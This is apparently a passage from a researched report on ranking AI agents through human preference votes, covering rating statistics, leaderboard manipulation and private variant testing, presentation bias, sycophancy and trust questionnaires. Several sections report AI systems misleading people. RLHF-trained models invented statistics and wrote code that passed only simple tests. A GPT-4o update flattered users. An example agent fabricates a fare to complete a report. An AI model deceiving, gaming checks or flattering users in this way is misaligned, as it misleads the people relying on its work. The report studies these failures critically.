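If 100 people cast 10 votes each and ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1.9 and the 1,000 votes are equivalent to about 530 independent ones. If 20 people cast 50 votes each instead, the design effect is 5.9 and the 1,000 votes are equivalent to about 170. To get the equivalent of 780 independent votes, researchers would need about 1,480 votes from people casting 10 each, or 4,600 from people casting 50 each.

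If ρ is 0.1, the roughly 1,500 votes that visitors cast in Computer Agent Arena, at about six per person, would provide about as much information as 1,000 independent votes. The true figure could be lower, because a few enthusiasts usually cast far more votes than average, or higher, because a person who sees a different pair of agents each time has less chance to favour the same agent repeatedly.

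Researchers can avoid guessing ρ by bootstrapping people instead of votes, so that all of one person's votes enter or leave the sample together. Kovuru and Jannu use a formula that serves much the same purpose, and they publish no interval when there are too few judges to calculate one. If three people had cast all 211 votes in their example, they would have published scores without intervals. When several judges vote on the same pair of attempts, the researchers combine the verdicts and count them once, because more opinions about the same pair don't add new attempts.

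### Ties and missing comparisons

The basic model has no place for ties, so researchers have to decide how to count them. Suppose A wins 60 votes, B wins 40, and another 100 are ties. Dropping the ties gives A a 60% win rate and a rating lead of 70 points. Counting each tie as half a win for each side gives A 110 wins out of 200, or 55%, and halves the lead to 35 points.

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chatbot Arena counts a decisive vote as two wins and a tie as one win and one loss, which is equivalent to counting a tie as half a win. More complex versions of the statistical model estimate how readily people call a tie. They are probably worth the added complexity for agents, since about a third of the votes in Computer Agent Arena were ties.

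The model can fill in missing comparisons only if something links the agents. Suppose one laboratory compares agent A with B and another compares C with D. No number of these votes can show whether A is better than C. The mathematician Lester Ford gave the exact condition in 1957: a chain of wins must lead from every agent to every other. A newcomer that has won all of its first 12 votes breaks this condition because no agent has beaten it. A higher score always fits its record better, so the best estimate is infinite. Kovuru and Jannu add a small penalty that keeps such scores finite, and they withhold an agent's fitted score until the agent has been in 30 comparisons.

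A ranking can also be wrong when too few pairs of models are compared directly. Singh and colleagues simulated 2,000 votes among seven models whose true strengths they had set. The calculated ranking was correct when every model was compared with every other, but it put the four weakest models in the wrong order when only some pairs were compared.

### What one score per agent assumes

A single score for each agent assumes that preferences are consistent: if people prefer A to B and B to C, they must prefer A to C. Groups of people can break this rule even when everyone in them is perfectly consistent. Suppose three employees compare three agents that file expense reports:

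| Judge | Cares most about | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | accuracy | A | B | C |
| Salesperson | speed | B | C | A |
| Manager | clear explanations | C | A | B |

Agent A beats agent B by two votes to one, B beats C by two to one, and C beats A by two to one. Each agent has three wins and three losses, so the Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same score and predicts an even split in every pair instead of the actual two-to-one split.

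The scores tie only because each pair meets equally often. If we keep the same proportions but collect three times as many votes on A against B as on each other pair, A comes out about 67 points ahead of B, with C between them. This ranking results from how the comparisons were scheduled, and no majority holds it. Researchers can check for this by comparing the model's predicted win rate for each pair with the observed rate, if there are enough votes per pair.

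Another assumption is that each agent's strength stays fixed. An agent's developer may update it during the study, and the tasks can change even when the agents don't. On Chatbot Arena, the share of requests in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, so a model that was good at Russian would have gained ground without changing, unless it had already been removed from the site. Singh and colleagues simulated this with four models and two kinds of task. One model, D, lost to B 90% of the time on the first kind and won 80% of the time on the second. When they removed D halfway through, just as the second kind of task became common, the final ranking of the four models changed.

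The model also assumes that all judges belong to one population. Suppose 100 accountants and 100 salespeople each compare agents A and B once. The accountants prefer B by 80 to 20 because it checks the bank statement, and the salespeople prefer A by 80 to 20 because it finishes the task. The total is 100 to 100, so the agents get identical scores, even though the favourite within each group leads by about 240 points. Readers in both groups could conclude from the tie that the choice doesn't matter, when it matters a great deal to nearly everyone. If 140 of the 200 voters had been accountants, B would have led by about 85 points, and readers might have attributed that lead to the agents rather than to the mix of voters.

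Separate rankings for each group or kind of task solve much of this, but each needs enough votes of its own. Researchers can also add terms to the model for things that sway votes, such as an answer's length and style, which are covered in the next section.

### When a few votes decide first place

Huang and colleagues tested how many votes someone would have to remove from a real dataset to change which model comes first. Trying every combination would take too long, so they estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two closely ranked models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the scores exactly. The changes they report are therefore certain, although removing fewer votes might sometimes also change the top model.

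| Dataset | Comparisons | Removed to change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 109,892 | 17 | 0.016% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena (building websites) | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (answers using web search) | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| ATP tennis matches | 278 | 6 | 2.2% |
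| MT-bench, human experts | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

On Chatbot Arena, the top two models were both versions of GPT-4. The two decisive votes were losses by the second-ranked version to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Upsets like these have the most influence because the ranking model gives them a very low probability, so fitting them lowers the loser's score noticeably. Huang and colleagues used a language model to review the two votes, and it classified both as untypical of what users would prefer.

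The result is less alarming than it sounds, because the test removes the votes that most affect the ranking, and any near-tie is fragile under such a worst-case test. If A beats B by 5,010 votes to 4,990, removing 21 of A's wins reverses the order, but that lead was too small to rely on anyway. The basketball data are nearly as fragile even though they involve no voters, so fragility is not evidence by itself of careless voting. The test does show that having 57,000 votes is not enough to make first place meaningful.

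*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) compares how many changes to the votes it takes to swap two neighbouring models with how many it takes to put the lower one far enough ahead that their confidence intervals no longer overlap. The second took about 13 times as many changes on average. Intervals therefore protect readers, but not completely. Huang and colleagues found arenas where the top model was no longer the sole leader after a small share of votes was removed, even when the ranking took intervals into account.

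MT-bench had the most stable rankings of the AI datasets. Huang and colleagues think its 80 carefully written questions and expert judges may explain this. But it also covered only six models, and the gaps between six models are likely to be wider than those between 64. The comparison doesn't separate these explanations, so it is weak evidence that experts produce more stable rankings.

### Manipulated and careless votes

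A few votes can decide a close ranking, whether or not they are sincere. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that reversing three votes changed the leader in the Chatbot Arena data. Careless voters do less damage per vote because their errors partly cancel out. Huang and colleagues cite an experiment in which replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places.

*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) simulated several kinds of manipulation on about 100,000 public votes for 55 models. These included dishonest votes, requests chosen to suit one model, and extra entrants that shift the scores of the others. Each kind could lift some models by 15 places or more, and a combination could lift one by up to 45. The largest gains needed up to 10,000 extra votes, but fewer than 2,000 could move many models up two or three places. The simulations used stored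 data, so they don't show how many of these votes a live site would catch.

In practice, adding a third agent changes the gap between the first two agents' scores because preferences vary with the task and the person. The expected gap would stay the same if votes followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, but the model ignores this variation. When preferences vary this way, a score behaves like an average over the opponents an agent happened to meet, so it changes when the opponents change. Fleisig and colleagues connect this to the Borda count, an election method with the same weakness.

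Websites use bot checks, limits on votes from one address, and filters for odd voting patterns to prevent manipulation. Since September 2025, Arena has also removed votes from people with statistically anomalous records. Agent arenas are in some ways easier to manipulate because they collect fewer votes. In Computer Agent Arena, 1% of the votes is only 22. But an agent has to work for many minutes before each vote, which makes manipulation slow and easier to notice.

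### Private testing and The Leaderboard Illusion

A developer can also gain an advantage even if every vote is honest. Singh and colleagues examined data on about 2 million comparisons and found that Chatbot Arena let developers test unreleased models under code names, see the scores, and publish only the model they chose. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google. These counts are approximate because the researchers identified the variants mainly by asking each model who had trained it. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

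The statistical problem is that every score contains some luck, and the highest of several scores probably contains more good luck than most. If β̂₁ to β̂_N are the estimated strengths of N variants, then

E[max(β̂₁, …, β̂_N)] > E[β̂_k]

for every variant k in the simple case where all the scores come from the same distribution. In the paper's simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points, according to its summary of results. The detailed description of the simulation gives about 50 points from twenty variants instead.

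The two figures can't both describe the same set-up. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten variants is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of twenty is 1.87 above it. A gain of 100 points from ten variants therefore implies a standard deviation of about 65 points, while a gain of 50 points from twenty implies about 27. The size of the gain depends almost entirely on how much the researchers assume the variants' scores differ.

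Singh and colleagues also submitted the same small model to the real site twice under different names. It scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

Arena, which operates the site, disputed much of this in its reply. It argued that the 100-point gain came from an arbitrary assumption about the spread and had nothing to do with the site's data. Its own simulation found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. It also noted that the two scores for the identical model had overlapping intervals. The technical note *Feedback on Figure 7* adds that the paper's simulation mixes the bias from luck with real differences between variants. If a developer tests ten different models and releases the best one, part of its higher score comes from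 its being a better model.

Arena is right about how much luck can raise a score. With 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of roughly 6 points, so the best of 50 identical models should score about 14 points too high, which is close to Arena's figure and far below 100 points. The gain from luck is much larger on small platforms. Computer Agent Arena had about 370 votes per agent. If a developer had entered ten identical agents there and published only the best score, that score would have been roughly 25 points too high, nearly as much as first place's lead over second.

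But Arena's argument addresses only part of the complaint. A developer that tries 27 variants can pick the one Arena's users like best, which gives it an advantage over a competitor that enters only one. The chosen variant may not be the best for anyone else. The overlapping intervals don't help much, because most readers look at the order, and the same model appeared in two different places. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, objected that the site's first response skipped this issue. He argued that letting companies choose from dozens of hidden scores encourages them to game the rankings and hides useful information about how well they are doing.

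Singh and colleagues also called private testing an undisclosed privilege of a few companies, while Arena said that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit variants. Arena also objected that the paper put open models at 8.8% of the data when the true figure was 40.9%. The two sides seem mostly to be using different definitions. The paper counts 8.9% for fully open-source models and another 29.7% for models whose weights are public, for a total of 38.6%.

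Singh and colleagues also claimed that developers with more Arena data can tune their models to it. They trained three versions of a model with different shares of Arena data. The win rate against a rival model rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with a 70% share, while the score on a general knowledge test fell slightly. Arena replied that a model, rather than people, had judged these wins on a fixed set of 500 questions. The experiment therefore shows that training on Arena's requests helps a model with similar requests, but not how many human votes the model would win.

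### What Arena changed

Arena has adopted some of the paper's recommendations. In its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena promised a public list of retired models from June 2025, after Singh and colleagues had found that 205 models had stopped appearing without notice, while the site listed 47 as retired. In July 2025 the site began to give less weight to pairs of models that meet often, so that heavily sampled models no longer dominate the calculation. This widened the intervals and produced more ties. It also reduces the scheduling problem in the three-agent example above, although no weighting can turn a cycle of preferences into a true ranking.

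LMArena first planned to put a "provisional" label on models that developers had tested privately. According to its *Leaderboard Policy*, the label would apply only if a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, and would last until 2,000 new votes had come in. Since September 2025, the site has put a "preliminary" label on any model tested anonymously before its release, until it has enough new votes. New votes reduce the bias that luck introduced into the original score, but slowly if the old votes still count. For example, adding 2,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones would leave about 60% of the bias.

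Arena has also begun to correct for biases in its own design. In May 2026 it started counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons, and found that these voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had been chatting with. Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley-Terry model, so that neither bias raises a model's score.

Singh and colleagues most urgently recommended publishing the score of every variant tested, with no option to withdraw it. They also proposed limiting each developer to, for example, three private variants at a time. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the policy in force in October 2026, includes neither measure. Developers may still test several variants before a release, as the site's capacity allows, and Arena still shares those results with them privately. Readers of the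 leaderboard can see that a new score is preliminary, but not how many other variants the developer tried.

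## How presentation and flattery change preferences

The Bradley-Terry model turns votes into scores but does not account for why people cast them. A judge who lacks the time or knowledge to check an agent's work still has to choose, and will often go by what is easy to see: how long and tidy the report looks, how confident it sounds, and whether it agrees with what the judge already believed.

### When a cue is worth following

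Such cues can be informative. Suppose 70% of the expense reports that agents file are correct, and that 80% of the correct reports are neatly laid out but only 40% of the wrong ones are. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a neat report is correct:

odds(correct, given neat) = odds(correct) × P(neat if correct) / P(neat if wrong) = (0.7 / 0.3) × (0.8 / 0.4) ≈ 4.7

The probability is 82% for a neat report and 44% for an untidy one, so an employee who can't check the receipts is right to prefer the neat report.

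The cue's value depends entirely on the last fraction. If developers train every agent to produce neat reports, the fraction becomes 1 and neatness carries no information. The fraction can also fall below 1. An agent that can't read a taxi receipt might admit this and leave the fare blank, or it might invent a fare and complete the form. Among reports with an unreadable receipt, the complete-looking ones are therefore more likely to be wrong.

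### What 2,038 votes on data analyses rewarded

*DSArena*, the data-analysis study mentioned in the first section, measured which visible features were associated with winning. Over four months, 779 users cast 2,038 votes on 12 language models, all running in the same agent software. For each comparison, the user picked one model, and the site added a second and showed the two analyses in random positions. An average run took 12 minutes and 28.5 tool calls, and the average PDF report had about 13 pages, more than most people would check line by line.

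Claude Opus 5 came first with a score of 1858, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol (1725) and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (1640). Users gave reasons for 1,751 of their votes and could tick several. They chose "more complete" for 60.9% of these votes, "more accurate" for 48.5%, "better charts" for 31.8% and "faster" for 11.1%. Claude Opus 5 led among the votes for completeness and charts, but GPT-5.6 Sol led among the votes for accuracy. The percentages don't show that users care less about accuracy than completeness, because completeness is much easier to see.

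To find out what went with winning, the researchers added nine measured features to the Bradley-Terry model:

ln [P(A wins) / P(B wins)] = δ + (η_A − η_B) + α₁z₁ + α₂z₂ + … + α₉z₉

Here A and B are the two display positions. δ is any advantage of being shown in position A, η is the underlying strength of the model shown in each position, and each z is the difference between the two analyses on one feature, such as the number of figures. For a feature with values q_A and q_B,

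z = [ln(1 + q_A) − ln(1 + q_B)] / s

where s is the standard deviation of these differences across all votes. Because of the logarithm, going from 2 figures to 5 counts as much as going from 5 to 11. Dividing by s puts minutes, pages and figures on the same scale.

The coefficient α is easier to interpret as an odds ratio, e^α. For figures this ratio is 1.68, so one standard deviation more figures multiplies an analysis's odds of winning by 1.68. If the analysis would otherwise have a 50% chance of winning, its odds rise from 1 to 1.68 and its chance rises to 63%. If it would otherwise have an 80% chance, its odds rise from 4 to 6.72 and its chance rises to 87%. An odds ratio of 1.68 corresponds to about 90 points on the rating scale from the previous section.

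The researchers fitted the model once for each feature alone and once with all nine together:

| Feature (more of it) | Share of votes won | Odds ratio, feature alone | Odds ratio, all nine together (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures | 57.2% | 1.51 | 1.68 (1.36 to 2.14) |
| Runtime | 69.3% | 1.83 | 1.59 (1.29 to 1.99) |
| Tables | 68.7% | 1.68 | 1.58 (1.34 to 1.91) |
| Generated files | 67.2% | 1.48 | 1.24 (1.01 to 1.57) |
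| Tool calls | 64.1% | 1.48 | 1.08 (0.74 to 1.55) |
| Model turns | 62.4% | 1.51 | 0.99 (0.67 to 1.48) |
| Tokens | 49.7% | 1.56 | 0.94 (0.66 to 1.32) |
| Words | 68.3% | 1.28 | 0.81 (0.52 to 1.26) |
| Pages | 50.4% | 1.31 | 0.73 (0.45 to 1.14) |

The wordier report won 68.3% of the time, but much of this apparent preference for length disappears once the model adjusts for who wrote the report and what else was in it. The adjusted interval for the effect of length, 0.52 to 1.26, is consistent with either a large penalty or a moderate bonus, so the result doesn't show that length is irrelevant. The numbers of words, pages and tables tend to rise and fall together, and 2,038 votes are too few to separate their effects well.

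### Padding or value

With such a model, researchers can rank agents by η alone, which estimates how each agent would do if all the reports had the same number of figures, tables and so on. This is the usual way to adjust a ranking for length and style. Researchers can't tell from the votes alone whether the adjusted ranking is fairer.

Suppose agent A usually includes more figures than agent B and wins 63% of their comparisons, but adjusting for the number of figures reduces A's win rate to 50%. The adjustment has removed a bias if the extra figures are decoration, but if they reveal an outlier that changes the conclusion, it has removed part of what made A's work better. The regression would produce the same coefficient in both cases because it counts the figures but doesn't measure how useful they are.

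The model terms don't solve this either, because η is a model's average strength and a model may do unusually well on a particular dataset. On that task it might both reach a better conclusion and have more to plot, and the regression would attribute the whole win to the figures. To separate the effect of the figures from that of the analysis, researchers could take one finished analysis, add or remove figures at random, and have a statistician judge which figures were useful.

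The same problem affects runtime. In *DSArena*, longer runs won more often, while Wang and colleagues found in Computer Agent Arena that speed and step count made little difference. These results are not directly comparable because Wang and colleagues looked only at sessions in which the user had marked both agents correct, so extra time could not help an agent win by getting the task right. *DSArena* did not restrict its comparisons this way. The tasks also differ. A desktop task such as locking a PDF is finished once the file is locked, whereas an agent with more time for a data analysis can test another model or check its assumptions.

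Users of *DSArena* therefore probably liked what the extra minutes produced and did not mind the wait enough to vote against it. Some users were less patient and stopped an unfinished run by hand after the other analysis was ready, and 80.6% of these stops came within ten minutes. If those sessions ended without a vote, the result leaves out the least patient users.

### How people and model judges differ

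*DSArena* also had GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and MiMo V2.6 Pro judge 500 of the comparisons. Each model agreed with the human vote 66.2% to 67.2% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. That may be close to the highest rate to expect. Only one person voted on each comparison, so nobody knows how often a second user would have agreed, but professionals in OpenAI's GDPval study agreed with each other only 71% of the time.

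People chose the report with more figures more often than the model judges did (69.7% of cases against 56.7%), and also the report with more pages (68.9% against 57.6%). The model judges more often chose the analysis with more tool calls (67.9% against 60.6%) and the one with more generated files (71.7% against 64.9%). Both groups usually preferred the slower analysis, and the model judges did so more often, although they did not have to wait for it. This supports the view that longer runs are preferred because of what they produce.

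However, these 500 comparisons don't look like a random sample of the votes. Across all 2,038 votes, the report with more pages won 50.4% of the time, and a random sample of 500 would almost never give 68.9%. The contrast between people and models still holds within the sample, since both judged the same pairs, but its size may differ elsewhere.

In 37 comparisons, the model judges agreed that one report had the better figures and the other was more correct. The judges picked the more correct report in 68% to 78% of these cases, while users picked it in 40.5%. In one case, a survival analysis (a study of the time until an event occurs), all three judges chose a report by GPT-5.6 Terra. Two of them praised it for accounting for people who had not yet had the event when the data ended, and for not treating a non-significant difference as proof of no difference. The user chose the other report,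 which had stronger charts.

This is the most direct evidence that people trade correctness for presentation in agents' work, but it is weaker than it looks. The model judges also decided which report was more correct, so their high rate partly measures their consistency. The 40.5% figure is 15 of 37 cases, which is compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 57%. Having a statistician judge the correctness of each report would have made this a much better test.

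Replacing the users with model judges would also have changed the ranking. The judges' rankings of the 12 models correlated with the users' ranking at 0.46 to 0.64. Some of the disagreement is noise, because 500 votes over 66 pairs of models is fewer than eight per pair.

Model judges respond to cues of their own, such as a large number of tool calls, which doesn't prove good work any more than a large number of charts does. Developers can bring a model judge closer to human preferences by training it on human votes, as Chi and colleagues did with 20,160 preference pairs. The judge will probably also learn any bias toward presentation in those votes. This is one reason to test it against verified correctness as well, which Chi and colleagues also did.

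### Confident wrong answers

Older research on single answers includes an independent check of who was right, which *DSArena* lacks. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hidden instructions told the models to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. Paid crowdworkers, who were told to look facts up, marked factual errors, and the researchers checked a subset themselves.

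| Tone | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers thought the authoritative answers were the most accurate, but the researchers found they were the least accurate. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong, but the crowdworkers seem to have taken the hesitant tone as a sign of error. The researchers checked only 300 answers across five sets of instructions, about 60 for each, so the differences within the researchers' column are uncertain, but the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large to be due to sampling chance.

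Hosking and colleagues also found that a bad impression of an answer on one point lowered its ratings on others. As an attention check, they showed some crowdworkers an answer to a different request. The answer was irrelevant but just as factual as before, yet the crowdworkers marked it as less factual. A separate group gave each answer an overall score. Refusing to answer lowered the score most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect. Scores correlated at 0.68 with how assertive an answer seemed. They also rose with length until answers became repetitive.

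When the form required people to look for particular errors before giving an overall score, the score depended more on those errors. A researcher who wants votes on an agent to reflect accuracy could therefore ask about accuracy first, but the votes would then no longer show what people notice unprompted.

These biases become more serious when developers use human judgements to train a model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns to predict which answers people will approve of, and the developer then trains the language model to give answers that the second model rates highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes answers better or only more convincing.

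The researchers used two tasks with known answers. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether it was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes to test it. The researchers paid more for correct verdicts and didn't tell participants which version of the model had written each response. For the reading task, they trained one version of the model on judgements of similar arguments and another on general votes from Chatbot Arena.

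| Task and training signal | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong answers that people accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed, so nearly all of the extra approval was undeserved. In the first row, people were wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so laziness does not explain their errors. The trained model invented statistics, made its arguments more consistent, and wrote tangled programs that passed the students' simple tests but failed on harder cases.

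As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the models on true correctness instead, and the answers improved and misled people far less often. The fault therefore lay in the training signal, not in reinforcement learning itself. For programming, though, the faulty signal was an imitation of human judgement. The researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because students in a pilot had relied on simple tests.

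The time limit also makes the result more extreme. Most people need well over ten minutes to read a passage of 5,000 tokens, so readers with three minutes had to rely mainly on the argument. A judge with a few minutes to assess a 300-step trajectory is in a similar position, but someone who knows the document well is not. The models were small and dated from 2023, so the error rates are weak evidence about current systems.

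More recent work suggests that preference training may not always have this effect. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) wrote 360 prompts that invited a model to take over a personal decision or confirm a dubious belief. They drew 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used a preference model (the kind of model that predicts approval in RLHF) to pick the best. The share of picked answers that did what the prompt invited changed little as the number of answers to pick from increased. The preference model had been trained for honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may explain why this result differs from that of Wen and colleagues. Picking the best of 32 answers is also a weaker form of optimization than full training.

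### Agreement and flattery

A sycophantic system tends to agree with or flatter its user even when this makes its answers less accurate. This is a particular problem for preference studies in which users rate answers to their own requests, because the judge is also the person being flattered. A crowdworker rating someone else's conversation may be misled by a confident tone, but has no personal stake in praise for that user's business plan.

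The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI finished releasing on April 25, 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update made several changes, including adding a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI didn't publish an experiment isolating the effect of the ratings.

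The failure of the pre-release tests is better documented. Automated evaluations looked good. In a trial with a small share of users, OpenAI compared thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage, and people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response, which it later called the wrong decision.

Flattery could raise all three measures in the trial, so none could serve as a check on the others. A user who enjoys flattery will rate it highly, choose it over a blunter answer and come back. The trial also used thumbs ratings to evaluate a model that had been trained on thumbs ratings. None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy directly. The company has since said it will add such tests and block a release over behaviour problems even when user trials look good.

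Experiments confirm that people tend to favour agreeable assistants. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also ran three experiments with 2,405 participants on conflicts between people. In one, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read either a sycophantic or a less flattering answer. According to the 2025 preprint, those who read the sycophantic answer rated its quality 0.63 points higher, their trust in the system's performance 0.46 points higher and their wish to use it again 0.82 points higher. They also rated themselves 2.08 points more in the right and rated their willingness to repair the relationship 1.34 points lower.

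The answers thus changed people's view of the conflict much more than their view of the assistant. A preference study would have recorded only the change in their view of the assistant, and counted it in the assistant's favour.

Many people also choose an agreeable assistant after trying others. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 participants had a short conversation with each of three assistants, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic assistant, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. Those who chose it mostly said that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than participants who chose another assistant to say that theirs gave the most useful advice. Nearly half of the participants chose one of the other two.

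Flattery may reduce trust when people notice it. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) divides sycophancy into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement, and reports how people rated chatbots on each. People trusted a chatbot less the more obsequious it seemed (correlations of −0.26 and −0.34), and slightly more the more excited it seemed (0.24 and 0.25). Uncritical agreement had almost no relation to trust. Because these are correlations between ratings given by the same person, they don't show what caused what. But they are consistent with the experiments if agreement wins people over mainly when they take it for good judgement. In that case, preference studies would detect crude flattery but miss subtler flattery.

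There is less evidence that the pursuit of approval has made models steadily more sycophantic. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) used a language model to rate how much chatbots flattered and agreed with users, and found no substantial trend over time.

Sharma and colleagues used a language model to classify more than 500,000 conversations that Claude users had rated with a thumb up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Users gave more favourable ratings than average to conversations that could distort their beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming a story of persecution or by scripting every message to a partner. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, severe cases of each kind occurred less than once in a thousand conversations.

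Some conversations contained signs that the harm had already happened. Ratings were well below average where users had sent a message the model wrote or adopted its value judgement. They were still above average where users had come to hold a false belief, presumably because those users didn't know it was false. Anthropic's summary is that people rate these conversations favourably in the moment and poorly after acting on them, which fits the first group but not the second. The first group's low ratings are partly a result of the method, because the classifier often identified that group by users' expressions of regret. The study can't show how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

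### Sides, order and names

Where an attempt appears and who made it also influence preferences, though neither is part of the work itself. Assigning sides at random keeps position from favouring either agent.

Randomising which agent appears on the left doesn't recover the votes of people who choose by position. Suppose people who look at the work prefer agent A 70% of the time, and one voter in five picks the left regardless. A's expected win rate is then 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 50% = 66%, and its lead shrinks from 147 Elo points to 115. *DSArena* estimates the strength of this habit with the δ term in its regression but doesn't report the value. Order seems to matter little when people try assistants one after another. In the experiment with three assistants, participants were no more likely to choose the one they had tried first (p = 0.81).

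Hiding agents' names is less effective when their style can give them away, as it could in GDPval. Gupta and Chandwani randomised sides for every vote and hid both the agents' identities and the model judges' scores. This prevents experts from following a known name or score, but not from recognising a familiar layout. *DSArena* has a further weakness because each user picked one of the two models, so a user who chose a favourite knew it was there and could look for it.

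Researchers can measure how well blinding worked by asking judges, after they vote, to guess which agent was which. If the guesses are no better than chance, the blinding worked. To measure a brand's effect directly, researchers could show the same work under different names. Cheng and colleagues did something similar with the type of source. According to The Decoder, telling participants that an answer came from an AI did not weaken the effect of sycophancy. This result suggests that a warning label is a poor remedy for flattery, but it does not show how much a particular company's name would change votes.

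### Is style part of what users want?

A defender of preference data could say that much of this treats taste as error, and that an adjusted ranking replaces what users want with what researchers think they should want. People who commission an analysis have to understand it, and a good chart can show in seconds what would take a page to explain. *DSArena* itself makes this argument, and adds that model judges may undervalue clear communication. Manner also matters in conversation. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* points out that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, no single default personality can suit everyone.

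The defence is convincing for some of the evidence. People who chose the sycophantic assistant because it was easy to talk to seem to have known what they were getting. Someone who wants a report for a presentation may reasonably prefer ten good charts to one more robustness check.

When presentation changes what people believe about the substance, their preference can't be defended as a matter of taste. Hosking and colleagues asked about factual errors, and Wen and colleagues paid people to identify wrong answers, so nobody in those studies was expressing a taste for false statements. The users in *DSArena* who preferred reports with charts may have known that the other report was sounder, or may have had no idea. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) notes that truthfulness is among the traits people mention most often when asked what they want from AI, so many users who unknowingly chose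 the less sound report would probably object if they found out.

The defence also assumes that the user is the only person affected. The experiments on conflicts did not measure the preferences of the person who never received an apology.

Researchers could test how much of a preference is taste by asking people for it twice. The employee with the expense report would first vote as usual, then see the paper taxi receipt and the log of what each agent had done, and vote again. If she still prefers agent A's finished report to agent B's draft, she values a finished report more than an accurate one. If she switches to B, her first vote depended on her not knowing that A had made up the fare.

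## Measuring trust by asking people and by watching them

If the employee votes again after seeing the taxi receipt, researchers learn which agent she prefers once she knows the facts, but not whether she will check next month's report before it goes out. To find that out, they can ask her how much she trusts the agent or record what she does with its work. The two methods often give different results, partly because each has its own faults.

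### Trust questionnaires

The most widely used trust questionnaire comes from *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998), a report for the US Air Force that was followed by a journal version in 2000. People rate 12 statements about a system from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five statements express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". The other seven are favourable or neutral, such as "The system is dependable" and "I am familiar with the system".

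Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one dimension. Researchers therefore usually reverse the distrust ratings, by subtracting each from 8, and average all 12. An employee who gives 2 to every statement of distrust and 6 to all the others scores 6. Someone who agrees with everything and gives 6 throughout scores

(5 × 2 + 7 × 6) / 12 ≈ 4.3

which is slightly above the midpoint of 4. Careless agreement therefore counts as mild trust.

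*Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* (Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, 2019) found that the original version of the questionnaire skews ratings upwards. The questionnaire has more favourable statements than unfavourable ones, but this probably explains only a little of the skew, since it adds just a third of a point even for someone who agrees with every statement. A constant skew would matter little to researchers who compare two agents on the same questionnaire, but it would mislead anyone who takes an average of 5 out of 7 as proof that people trust an agent.

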